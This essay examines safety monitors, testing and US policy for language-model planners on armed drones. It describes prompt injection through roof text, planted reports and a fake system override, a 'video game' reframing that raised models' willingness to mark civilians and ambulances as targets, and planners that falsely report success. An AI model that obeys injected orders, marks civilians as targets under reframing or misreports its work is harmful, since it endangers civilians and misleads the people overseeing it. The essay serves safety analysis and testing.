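Suppose a commander approves an attack on a truck that carries rockets under a canvas cover. The commander draws an authorized area, four kilometres by three, around the farmland where the truck has stopped, and sets a time window that closes at 14:30. At 14:05 the truck drives into a wood and the drone's camera loses it. Two minutes later, on a track 900 metres away, the camera picks up a farmer's truck of the same model and colour, carrying irrigation pipes under a canvas cover. The planner misidentifies it as the rocket truck coming out of the wood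 and sends a command to attack it at the new position.

The monitor then runs every check that the commander's engineers have given it.

| Check | Reading for the new command | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Format | An attack command with a position, height and time in the right units | The format is the same for any vehicle |
| Permission | The planner may send attack commands on this mission | The permission covers a type of command |
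| Altitude and speed | 120 m and 25 m/s | Both are inside the permitted ranges |
| Geofence | Route and target at least 600 m inside the boundary | The commander drew the boundary around land, not around a vehicle |
| Time | Arrival in 36 seconds, at about 14:08 | The window is open for another 22 minutes |
| Energy | 52% left; 4.5% to reach the truck and 30% to get home | The remaining 17.5% is above the 10% reserve |
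| Separation | No aircraft or obstacle near the route | The path really is clear |
| Backup | The drone can turn away at any point and reach its recovery area | The truck's identity has no effect on the drone's flight |
| Weapon release | Predicted impact inside the area and the time window | The limit covers only place and time |
| Object type | Classifier score of 0.93 for "truck", against a minimum of 0.9 | It is a truck |
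| Mission rule | No release until the operator has approved the attack | The operator approved it at 13:50 |

The failure in the last row is partly a drafting mistake. In temporal logic the rule is ¬release W approved, and its automaton moved to "approved" at 13:50 and stayed there. A better rule would tie each approval to an object, so that the drone may release a weapon at object 7 only after the operator has approved object 7. That would stop the attack if the tracking software gave the pipe truck a new number. But if the software also treats the two sightings as one truck, the pipe truck gets the number 7 and the attack satisfies the better rule too.

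Tightening the other limits would not help, because every reading in the table would be the same if the rocket truck had come out of the wood instead. A limit strict enough to block the order for the pipe truck would also block it for the rocket truck in the same place.

### Where these orders come from

The planner in this example picked the wrong object. Other wrong orders have different causes, and each needs a different remedy.

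Sometimes the target matches the order, but the information about it is out of date. On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. The United States had classified the building as a naval facility, and US officials quoted in press reports attribute the strike at least partly to outdated intelligence. According to The Decoder, which cites the *Los Angeles Times*, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. A monitor that compared a drone's target with the database entry would therefore have found a match. Investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, so the official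 account may still change.

A planner can also misread what the commander wants. "Deal with the trucks leaving the depot" might mean photographing their number plates, but a planner might take it as an order to attack. Mistranslating mission rules into symbols is the same kind of error.

An order may be clear and accurate but come from somebody with no authority to give it. For example, an officer authorized to redirect a drone only within one sector might send it into another. Language-model planners have an extra weakness because they receive both orders and reports as text. A planner can mistake a message painted on a roof, or a sentence planted in an intelligence report, for an order. The fake system override in the DroneServer tests exploited this weakness.

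The last cause is a series of small changes that compound errors in the task itself. Suppose the mission software lets the planner move the target position by up to 300 metres at a time, so that the drone can follow a moving vehicle. Six changes can move the target position 1.8 kilometres. Descriptions can drift too, from "the rocket truck" to "the truck that met the rocket truck" to "the house where that truck stopped". Anyone who compares each version only with the one before it will find little to object to.

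### The Patriot shootings of 2003

American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal and received no reply, though a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. They fired, but the track was a Tornado jet, and both men aboard died. US Central Command's own investigation found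 that the crew had followed procedures and were not negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The British board thought the Patriot's criteria were too broad. Engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so an ordinary descent towards an airfield could satisfy them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado did not respond to the IFF query probably because its IFF equipment had lost power without warning the crew. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

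Friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles that even rare mistakes made up a large share of Patriot's engagements. In its report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. Two mistaken shootings in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, which would be an excellent error rate in most image-recognition tests. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory study, counts only 11 targets that US batteries fired on in the whole campaign, and two of them, or 18%, were friendly. A drone that searches farmland for one rocket truck among hundreds of farm vehicles has the same problem. Its classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of test pictures is a poor guide to how often it will attack the wrong truck.

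The Patriot's criteria were slightly better than this comparison suggests. They addressed what the object was and whether it was hostile, whereas the drone's monitor checked only whether the object was a truck.

### What language models mark as targets

*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), published on 17 November by the model-evaluation company Vals AI, describes a test of whether commercial models would pick targets from images. Vals AI tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

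For the main exercise, the researchers built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. It contained trenches, villages, armoured vehicles and soldiers, as well as civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances. They placed almost 200 camera views in the scene, saved frames to simulate footage from attack, bomber and observer drones, and asked the models to mark the targets.

*You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 each marked at least one target 71% of the time. Describing the task as a video game raised the rate from 36% to 82% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 6% to 92% for GPT-6 Astra. These percentages measure willingness to mark targets, not error rates, because correctly marking an armoured vehicle counts the same as marking an ambulance. Vals AI reports separately that models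 often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated.

In a longer exercise, models looked at a series of drone images and reported whether people were visible. A strike followed each positive report, and the model then received an image of the aftermath. Most models continued after seeing casualties. In one run, GPT-6 Astra also chose where the drone went next. It worked through all 30 locations and received an aftermath image after 20 of its reports. The remaining exercise used real satellite images of an area in Minab with a school beside a military complex, and many models marked the school.

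Vals AI did not measure targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of armed conflict or performance in real military work. Most of the drone scenes were computer-generated. It also did not ask models to decide on strikes, which models usually refuse to do. The results therefore can't give a failure rate for a drone's planner.

These results do show that a planner's refusals are a poor substitute for a check. If a few words about a game can take a model from 6% to 92%, its behaviour with one mission prompt is weak evidence about its behaviour with another. A box drawn around an ambulance is also a well-formed output. If it were converted into coordinates inside the authorized area, it would pass most of the checks in the table. The object-type check would stop it only if the classifier could tell an ambulance from a truck.

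### What no monitor can tell apart

How much a better monitor can help depends on its measurements. Wan and colleagues' first theorem bounds safety violations for any planner, and their second shows that no monitor can avoid a trade-off when two situations look alike but call for different decisions.

Take one command, "attack the truck on the track". In the good case the truck carries rockets and the command is right. In the bad case it carries pipes and the command is wrong. Three numbers describe the monitor's position:

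- α is the chance that the monitor permits a wrong command in the bad case.
- β is the chance that it refuses the right command in the good case.
- δ is the distinguishability of the two cases, from 0 to 1. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two cases give to any event the monitor can observe. At 0 the observations follow exactly the same pattern, and at 1 they never overlap.

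The theorem is

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The proof starts from the bad case, where the monitor permits the attack with probability at most α. The monitor's decision depends only on what it observes and any random choices it makes, so the probability that it permits the attack differs by at most δ between the two cases. In the good case, the monitor therefore permits the attack with probability at most α + δ and refuses it with probability at least 1 − α − δ.

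If distinguishability is 0.2 and 1% wrong admissions are allowed, the monitor must refuse at least 79% of good orders in the ambiguous case. This does not affect good orders in clear situations. If one good order in ten is this ambiguous, the theorem implies that the monitor must refuse about 8% of all good orders.

Suppose the only visible difference between the trucks is a patch on the rocket truck's canvas, which the camera detects on one pass in five, and the camera never reports a patch that isn't there. The distinguishability is then 0.2. A monitor that permits an attack only when the camera detects the patch will never admit the pipe truck, but it will refuse the rocket truck 80% of the time. Allowing the monitor to admit the pipe truck 1% of the time would lower that refusal rate to 79% at best.

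More passes can help. If each one gave the camera an independent one-in-five chance of seeing the patch, ten passes would raise the distinguishability to 0.89 and lower the minimum refusal rate to about 10%. At 40 seconds a pass, that would take nearly seven minutes. But if the patch is on the side facing away from the drone's route, all ten passes will miss it. Wan and colleagues show that more observations don't help when they follow the same pattern in both cases. For one standard model of noisy measurement, their upper limit on distinguishability grows with the square root of the number of measurements, so taking four times as many doubles the limit.

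Wan and colleagues write about states of a physical system and never discuss targets, so applying their theorem to target identity is an inference from the proof. The proof requires only that a command be acceptable in one state and unacceptable in another, and nothing in it prevents the state from including what is under the canvas.

Wan and colleagues also describe three ways to operate safely without resolving the ambiguity. The designer can rule out the bad case beforehand. For example, if soldiers have closed the roads and confirmed that no other truck is in the area, the pipe truck can't be there, but the guarantee then depends on the soldiers being right. The monitor can permit only commands that are acceptable in both cases, such as following the truck and photographing it. If no such command exists, the backup takes over. They add that a designer who deliberately accepts some risk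 has further options. If the vehicle only follows the truck or the backup takes over, the rocket truck may get away.

### Checking who gave the order

A monitor can require a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, on every order that names a target. The planner doesn't hold the key. In the truck example, the commander signed an order to attack the rocket truck. The planner's command to attack a vehicle somewhere else has no signature, so the monitor refuses it. Text on a roof or in a planted report has no signature either, so requiring one is the most direct defence against missing authority.

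The signature has to cover the whole order, including the drone's identity, the target, the area, the expiry time and a serial number. Otherwise an enemy could record a valid order and replay it the next day. The monitor also needs a list of what each key holder may order, because an officer from the wrong sector can have a valid key.

A signature shows who sent an order but not whether the order is right. An order with outdated coordinates still passes the signature check if a commander signed it. If the order names a place rather than an object, a farmer who parks there becomes an approved target.

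Accepting only signed changes of target is mainly a problem under jamming. A drone can't receive a signed change when its link is down, which is just when an onboard planner should be most useful. Being unable to switch an attack to a new target is probably acceptable, but the drone should still be able to abort the attack, so cancelling should need no signature.

In the Tornado case, the aircraft's failure to answer an identity check counted as evidence that it was hostile. A missing signature on an order should instead prevent the attack, so that a broken radio leads to a missed target.

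### A second source that can disagree

Independent observations make the trucks easier to tell apart. A thermal camera might show different loads under the canvas, a second drone might see the side with the patch, and a soldier near the wood might have seen the rocket truck stay there.

The gain from adding a source depends on how independent the sources are. If two cameras both mistake the pipe truck for the rocket truck because of its silhouette, the second camera adds almost nothing. The same problem arises when the planner and the monitor share a satellite receiver.

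Agreement between sites can make operators more confident in a wrong identification, as happened with the second friendly aircraft that Patriots shot down. On 2 April 2003, a battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The command centre ordered two launches, and the pilot died. Three sites had agreed, but both batteries used the same type of radar and software, and the centre had heard from one of them before making its own designation. The published summary doesn't explain why they all made the error, so a shared technical cause is likely but unproven.

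Requiring agreement also increases false rejections. If each sensor recognizes the right truck 90% of the time, independently of the other, both recognize it only 81% of the time, so the system wrongly rejects it 19% of the time instead of 10%. A small drone also has to carry and power the extra sensor. Sensors can't establish some facts, such as who owns the truck or whether the commander still wants it attacked.

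### Limits on how far a task may change

The remedy for drift is to compare every change with the order the commander originally approved. If each new position must be within 300 metres of the approved one, six changes of 300 metres can't add up to 1.8 kilometres. The planner's errors can't accumulate beyond this limit because, like a fence, it stays fixed.

A fixed distance limit works for a building but not for a moving vehicle. A truck at 10 metres per second leaves a 300-metre circle within a minute, and the monitor would then refuse an attack on the truck the commander approved. A limit on how long the camera may lose sight of the truck is more useful. If the truck can reach 15 metres per second, then after two minutes out of sight it could be anywhere within 1,800 metres, and the pipe truck 900 metres away is a plausible match. After 40 seconds it could be no more than 600 metres away,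 and a simple calculation would rule out the pipe truck. If the approval lapses after ten seconds out of sight, the truck can have moved at most 150 metres, and the area that could contain a wrong match is 144 times smaller than after two minutes.

That rule would have stopped the attack in the example. It would also cancel many good ones, because trees, bridges and clouds often hide trucks from view. A drone whose approval has lapsed has to carry its weapon home or to a recovery area, which is hazardous.

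Distance is not a meaningful way to compare the wording of tasks, and using a language model to judge whether two descriptions are similar would put an unverified component in the monitor. A fixed rule that lets the planner do less than the commander approved, but not more, is easier to verify. The planner may always do less, for instance by waiting, choosing a safer approach or giving up. It needs a new order to add a target, enlarge the area, extend the time or choose a more destructive action. This rule is crude and stops the planner from pursuing an unexpected but legitimate target on its own, but an engineer can check every case.

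### Asking a person

Human approval can in principle catch errors from all five causes, since a person can ask whether the farmer has a truck like that, or telephone the unit that last saw it. The observation limit theorem covers any way of turning the same observations into a decision, including a person looking at the same picture. A person may interpret the picture better than the drone's software does, but can't beat the limit without additional information. A reviewer who receives only the drone's image, its coordinates and a list of passed checks may have no such information.

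The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide and little information beyond the software's classification. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. Waiting would have been an easy way to get more information, but the crew were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

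Hawley traces this trust to years of decisions. Operational tests had repeatedly shown that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft, and software upgrades did not fully fix the problem. The crews' training never took these results into account and consisted largely of routine drills. The Army often put inexperienced people in key positions, and the crews' job gradually changed from operating the system to supervising its automation. Hawley calls the result automation bias, meaning unwarranted reliance on the machine's recommendations, and argues that a soldier who accepts them uncritically is not in control of the decision. The Defense Science Board also concluded that operators needed more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

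Wrong orders are harder to find when there are many to review. By O'Connor's account, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people shared that work, so 86 seconds is not how long each review took, but Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. It is also difficult to stay alert when errors are rare. If one person reviews 40 requests an hour and 1% are wrong, that person will approve about 100 good requests for each bad one.

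A drone designer can make it more likely that a person catches a wrong order. The request for approval should include the last confirmed sighting of the approved truck, how long the camera lost it, and the age of any map or database entry behind the order. The request should go to a person through a channel where the planner can't answer it. DroneServer instead sent its confirmation codes to the same model that had asked to cut the motors. If no answer comes, the drone should hold or go home. An enemy can then prevent attacks by jamming the link, and a commander who won't accept that would have to allow attacks without human approval.

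People also need to check what happened afterwards. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one will check the answer later, whoever made the decision. A later check can't help the people at the target, but it may be the only way for a commander to learn how often approvals are wrong.

### Whether envelopes make people careless

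An envelope could arguably make wrong orders more dangerous, because people take many passed checks as a sign that the order is right. In the truck example they would be mistaken. Both trucks give the same readings, so passing those checks is no evidence about which truck it is.

The argument for envelopes is that they leave people with less to judge. An operator who can rely on the monitor to check fuel, airspace and boundaries can use the whole review to assess the target.

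Both effects can be large, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a planner proposes 100 retaskings, of which eight would crash the drone or take it outside its area, and two are safe to fly but have the wrong target. Without a monitor, a wary reviewer catches 80% of each kind, so on average two bad orders get through, including 0.4 with the wrong target. Now add a monitor that catches all eight unsafe orders. If the reviewer relaxes and catches only half of the wrong targets, one bad order gets through on average. Total errors halve, but attacks on the wrong target more than double, from 0.4 to 1. If the reviewer instead uses the time saved to examine targets and catches 90% of the wrong ones, only 0.2 get through.

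The Patriot shootings support the critics, since crews trusted a system whose designers had test results showing that it could misclassify aircraft. However, they are an imperfect guide to runtime assurance because the Patriot software identified objects for its crews. A platform-level monitor does not identify targets, and an operator who understands this has less reason to defer to it. Whether operators understand this depends largely on what they see. A single green light for "all checks passed" encourages the mistake the critics describe, while a display that lists "target identity: not checked" beside the results for fuel and airspace directs attention to the judgment the operator still has to make. Trainers could test whether operators act on that line by adding unannounced wrong targets to exercises and counting how many they approve.

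## Testing the assembled system and deciding whether to accept it

Parts that work separately can still fail together, as the monitor and the late backup did in Desai and colleagues' simulations. Such faults are easier to find if the test team adds one part at a time, because a new failure then probably involves the newest part.

### From the monitor alone to a flight

The team first tests the monitor alone. A test program gives it a vehicle state and a command, then compares its output with a result calculated by a different engineer. The most useful cases are just on either side of a limit. The fence drone needs 37.1 metres at 15 metres per second, so the tests should include 37.0 and 37.2 metres. They should also include old readings, missing readings and heights measured from the wrong reference point. At DroneServer's median speed, a million checks take about two minutes.

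Next, the team connects the monitor to the autopilot, the backup and a simulated vehicle, and replaces the planner with a script that sends bad commands. A language model may decline to send them, as models often did in DroneServer's fence trials. A script can also send the same command at the same moment every time, so engineers can reproduce a failure, fix it and check the fix. The team should also keep the computer busy with other software during these runs to find out whether the backup still starts on time.

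The third stage adds the language model, still in simulation. The model may repeat a refused command, stop too early or report a success that never happened, so the team should score each mission from the simulator's record of where the drone went. In some runs, an operator should use the real approval screen, and the team should mix in wrong orders without warning the operator.

The last stage is flight with a safety pilot, who can take control through a link that bypasses both the planner and the monitor. If the drone is armed, it carries an inert weapon for these tests. The test fence should be well short of anything the drone could hit. If the monitor fails and the drone crosses the fence at 15 metres per second, a pilot who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 4 metres per second squared will stop it 50.6 metres beyond the fence. With less room than that, the pilot would have to take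 over early. If the pilot takes over before the monitor needs to act, the run doesn't test the monitor, so the team should record it as "no result" rather than a pass.

### Sending faults as commands

A planner may misread an order, use an outdated map or follow an instruction painted on a roof, but in each case the monitor receives the result as a command. The team can test the monitor against all of these causes, without reproducing them, by injecting faults where commands enter the monitor.

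*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* defines each injected fault by its type, trigger, duration, severity and expected hazard. A mild restricted-area fault makes the car graze the edge of the area, and a severe one sends it straight through. Tsai and Hariri triggered faults where they mattered most, such as on the approach to a checkpoint, and let some partly clear. Even with the full monitor, the car violated a restricted area in 15% of missions, compared with 31% without a monitor. A drone team could grade its fence faults the same way, from a waypoint two metres outside the fence to one 50 kilometres away.

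The script should also send orders that look normal but are wrong, such as a waypoint at the second pier, last month's coordinates for a vehicle that has since left, or six small target changes that add up to 1.8 kilometres. Each wrong order should be paired with the same command in a situation where it is right, because a monitor that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only wrong orders. For example, the rocket truck comes out of the wood in one run, and the pipe truck does in the other. Across these pairs, the share of wrong orders that the monitor accepts estimates α in Wan and colleagues' observation limit, and the share of right orders that it refuses estimates β.

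Someone who hasn't seen the monitor's rules should write these orders. Otherwise the faults will tend to match the rules, as they did in Tsai and Hariri's tests, and the results will look better than they should. The team also needs tests with false positions and blocked cameras, because sending bad commands to a monitor with perfect sensors doesn't test the sensors.

### What to measure

A single score would hide most of what these tests can reveal. The team should report at least seven measures separately.

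| Measure | How to calculate it | What a bad value reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary violations | Runs in which the drone's true position crossed a limit, divided by runs in which a command would have taken it across | A gap in the monitor, a late backup or a wrong assumption about the vehicle |
| Interventions per hour | Commands changed or refused, divided by hours under the planner | If high, a poor planner or tight limits; if near zero, perhaps tests that were too easy |
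| False rejections | Acceptable commands refused, divided by all acceptable commands | Margins that are too wide, poor sensors or a mistranslated rule |
| Missed mission faults | Wrong orders accepted, divided by all wrong orders sent | A missing rule, or a monitor without the information it needs |
| Backup success | Takeovers that ended in a safe state, divided by all takeovers | A recoverable set drawn too large, or backups that conflict |
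| Response time | Longest time from sensor reading to the start of the recovery | A shared processor or a check with no time limit |
| False success reports | Failed missions reported as successes, divided by all failed missions | Tools that report a command as done when the autopilot has only accepted it |

In Desai and colleagues' simulations, the backup avoided a potential failure about once an hour, but the drone also crashed about once every three hours. The first figure alone could suggest a healthy system, so the measures should be considered together.

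The share of wrong orders in the test also affects how often the monitor's refusals are correct. Suppose a monitor refuses 90% of wrong orders and 5% of right ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, about 95% of its refusals are correct. If only 1% of orders in service are wrong, 10,000 orders will produce 90 correct refusals and 495 mistaken ones. About 85% of refusals will then be mistaken, and operators may well start overriding the monitor out of habit.

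### Scoring the action apart from the diagnosis

A planner can diagnose a situation correctly and still propose an action it should not take. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing language models that advise industrial plant operators, scores a model's diagnosis of a fault separately from the action it recommends.

The model's answer becomes a structured record that must pass five gates. The record must be complete, rest on valid evidence, and address the relevant hazard. It must also propose an action that the plant's procedures authorize the model to take, and the action's physical consequences must be acceptable. The gates use fixed rules and simulations rather than a second language model as judge. A record that fails any gate gets no score, and the report identifies the first gate it failed and lists every failed check.

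The gates prevent a good result in one area from making up for a bad one in another. For records that pass the gates, Misra and colleagues calculate a weighted score in which the quality of the action under authority and procedure counts for 20%. Without the gates, a model with full marks for everything else could score 80% on a proposal it had no authority to make, such as an unauthorized attack by an armed drone.

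Holding, checking further and referring the decision to a person all count as valid actions, and one test case requires referral. By the same standard, a drone planner that loses sight of the truck and asks the commander what to do should pass, even if it never identifies the truck. A planner that correctly identifies the rocket truck but attacks it after the time window has closed should fail.

ADMITBench cannot yet support a decision about a drone. Its two plant profiles, for a chemical reactor and a distillation column, come from the same project, and Misra and colleagues report no results for any model. The benchmark has no held-back test cases, so a developer could tune a model to the published ones. A drone team would have to write its own profile, and an error in it would produce wrong verdicts.

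### How many clean trials are enough

If a system fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

DroneServer's 110 fence trials produced no violations, which puts the upper limit on the violation rate at 2.7%. Only 62 of those trials exercised the monitor, and counting only these raises the limit to 4.7%. The number of trials needed without a violation grows quickly for rarer failures.

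| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if none fail and about 47,000 if one fails. At 20 minutes per flight, 30,000 trials would take 10,000 hours.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a team makes ten flights at each of 30 sites without a failure. If all 300 flights are independent, the upper limit is 1%. If all flights at the same site would always have the same result, the team has effectively run 30 trials, and the limit is 9.5%. Simulation makes it easy to do many runs, but if the simulated drone brakes better than the real one, every run contains that error.

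Rare failures need proof as well as tests. A proof can cover every state in which the fence monitor might have to act, and tests can check the proof's assumptions about braking, delay and position error. If the drone brakes at 4 metres per second squared or harder in each of 59 independent stops, the team can be 95% confident that it would do so in at least 95% of stops under the same conditions.

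It helps to record the measurements as well as whether each test passed. If the weakest deceleration in the 59 stops was 5.5 metres per second squared, the assumption looks much safer than if it was 4.0. Similarly, a drone that stops 20 centimetres short of the fence passes, but it has used almost all of its 3-metre allowance.

Proof provides much less support for tests of wrong orders, because it cannot show that an order names the right truck. If a team sends 300 plausible wrong orders and the system catches them all, the team has shown only that the miss rate for orders of that kind is probably below 1%.

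### When somebody replaces the planner

Wan and colleagues' bound holds for any planner, so the proofs for the monitor and backup can remain valid after a change of language model. Engineers still have to confirm that the new planner sends the same commands in the same units and has no new route to the actuators. If the planner shares a computer with the monitor, they should also measure response times again, because a larger model may delay the monitor. The team should repeat all the scripted commands, since rerunning them takes almost no effort.

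Mission results from one planner do not carry over to a new one, which may misread different orders, recover differently from refusals and make different false reports. The team therefore has to repeat the simulated missions, the wrong-order tests and at least some of the flights. To reliably detect a fall in mission success from 90% to 85%, the team needs about 680 missions with each planner, although fewer may be enough if both planners fly the same missions.

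A planner can also change without a new model. Misra and colleagues treat the system prompt, tools, retrieved information, sampling settings and retry rules as part of the configuration under test. This definition also makes sense for drones, because turning off Grok 4.20's reasoning was enough to make it cut the motors in DroneServer's tests.

If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier might update it without telling the operator. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires US national security agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Civilian operators should want the same term in their contracts.

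### What the US directive requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It does not apply to unarmed vehicles such as the bridge quadrotor. For armed drones, it defines failure more broadly than a platform-level monitor does. It aims to minimize "unintended engagements", which include any use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. An attack on the pipe truck would be an unintended engagement even if the drone stayed within every limit.

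The directive requires realistic testing against adaptive adversaries, including analysis of unexpected behaviour. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. An envelope can enforce the time and area limits. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" but sets no numerical pass mark, so reviewers have to decide how many trials without a failure are enough.

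After the first operational tests, any change to the system needs further testing to show that it has not weakened critical safety features. The Pentagon's test director can order extra tests for each new operating state, and a change to the possible transitions between states may require retesting the whole system. These rules suit software whose states engineers can list. If a team replaces the language model but keeps the same commands and behavior tree, the list of states may not change, even though the new planner chooses very differently among them. A reviewer who looked only at the list could miss the need for new wrong-order tests.

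Most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The directive doesn't define "substantially", so whether a new language model requires a new review is a matter of judgement.

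Weapons intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected do not need this senior review, although the testing rules still apply. The drone in the truck example might qualify for the exemption because the commander chose the rocket truck, but the drone's planner could still switch to the wrong truck. If the commander had approved any truck of that model, the exemption would not apply, because under the directive, approving a general type of target does not count as selecting a specific one.

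These rules may soon change. The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public as of early December. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, though some may be classified. US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would reduce the risks if the revision speeds up fielding or shortens testing. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the existing reviews work because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies them to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

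### Who will do the testing

Frequent planner changes will require people and test sites as well as rules. In a Carnegie Endowment paper on military AI, former Army aviation officer Jake Steckler lists testing and oversight among the barriers slowing adoption of autonomous drones. But he wants the Pentagon to modernize them rather than remove them, by paying for test environments and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and by setting clear minimum requirements. Cutting the tests could slow adoption, since Steckler expects trust to determine how widely the military uses these systems. For a planner that changes every few months, a permanent simulator with a library of bad commands would probably be a better investment than a single large flight campaign.

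The Pentagon is short of staff for some of this work. The Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts for that work by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan were incomplete in April (reported in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with that plan, so a reviewer may find that the guidance for a particular test doesn't exist yet.

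### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who has to accept or reject the system should ask the developer for:

- a list of hazards, with the check or person responsible for catching each one, and a plain statement of the hazards that nothing covers;
- the proofs for the monitor and backup, with a flight measurement beside every assumption about braking, delay and sensor error;
- the results of attempts to reach the actuators without going through the monitor;
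- raw counts for all seven measures, including how many trials made the monitor act and how many different situations they covered;
- a record of every failed or discarded run, including those in which the safety pilot took over early;
- the paired right and wrong orders, the name of whoever wrote them, and the results for the monitor alone and with an operator;
- the exact planner configuration, and how the operator will find out if it changes;
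- a plan for collecting the same measures in service, with the name of a person who can ground the drones.

The reviewer can also approve the system for a narrower use than the developer requested. If the fence results are strong but the drone often accepts the wrong twin, it may be fit to photograph bridges over empty ground, but it should not be allowed to carry a weapon based on the same tests.
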